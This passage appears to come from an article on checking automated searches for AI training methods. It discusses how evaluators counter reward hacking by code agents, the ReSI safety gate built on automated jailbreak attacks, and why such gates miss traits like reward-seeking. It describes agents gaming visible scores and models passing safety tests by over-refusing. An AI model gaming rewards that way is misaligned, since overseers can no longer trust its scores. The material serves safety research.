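If people cannot read every candidate, the evaluator must check more. The simplest improvement is to test each candidate under more conditions. Lange and colleagues' new benchmark uses several sets of inputs and starting values, so a kernel cannot pass by storing one answer. It also measures running time in more than one way.

Researchers can also compare the score available to the search with results on hidden, more realistic tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of attempts by agents built on three leading models. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which the gap between visible scores and hidden results grew as tasks became longer and more complex, so a check on short, simple tasks may miss much of the problem.

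An evaluator could also require a new model to be safe. *ReSI*, whose full name is Recursive Safety Improvement, automates the search for training methods that make a language model resist harmful requests. Each round has three stages:

1. Automated attackers try to make the current model give harmful answers, and the system saves the successful attacks.
2. The system tries many combinations of attacks and training methods in short, cheap runs.
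3. It trains fully with the most promising combinations and adjusts them according to the results.

A new model can replace the current one only if it is safer, still follows instructions well and does not refuse too many harmless requests. Without the limit on refusals, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. If several models qualify, the system chooses the safest, and if none do, it keeps the current model and stops.

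ReSI measures losses in other abilities against the original model instead of the previous round's, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each round could make the model 2% worse at following instructions, ten rounds could make it 18% worse (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A 2% limit measured against the original model would cap the total loss at 2%.

The researchers tested ReSI on four models, using a kind of multi-turn attack that was not used in training. The attack's average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. These attacks succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading commercial and open models in the comparison.

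A search for better optimizers or learning rules could use the same kind of gate. It would still rank candidates by capability, but accept only those whose trained models passed the safety tests. This would be difficult for three reasons.

A gate checks only for the traits its designers thought of. ReSI tests whether a model gives harmful answers and whether it refuses harmless requests, but these tests would not reveal reward-seeking. Developers could add the test that Højmark and colleagues used, but it requires training every tested model further.

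A large search will also find candidates that pass its tests by luck. If each unsafe candidate has a 1% chance of passing, about ten out of 1,000 will pass. Developers therefore need some tests that are not used for selection, like the unfamiliar attack in the ReSI experiments.

Finally, the models that a search has enough compute to train may be too small to show the trait. The search behind Lion trained each candidate's model for at most 20 minutes on one chip, and such a model could not reason about what its grader rewards. Developers would have to use the few best candidates to train larger models, then test those models. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside experts routinely assess whole training runs at leading AI companies. Such an assessment could cover an optimizer or learning rule found by a search and the model trained with it.
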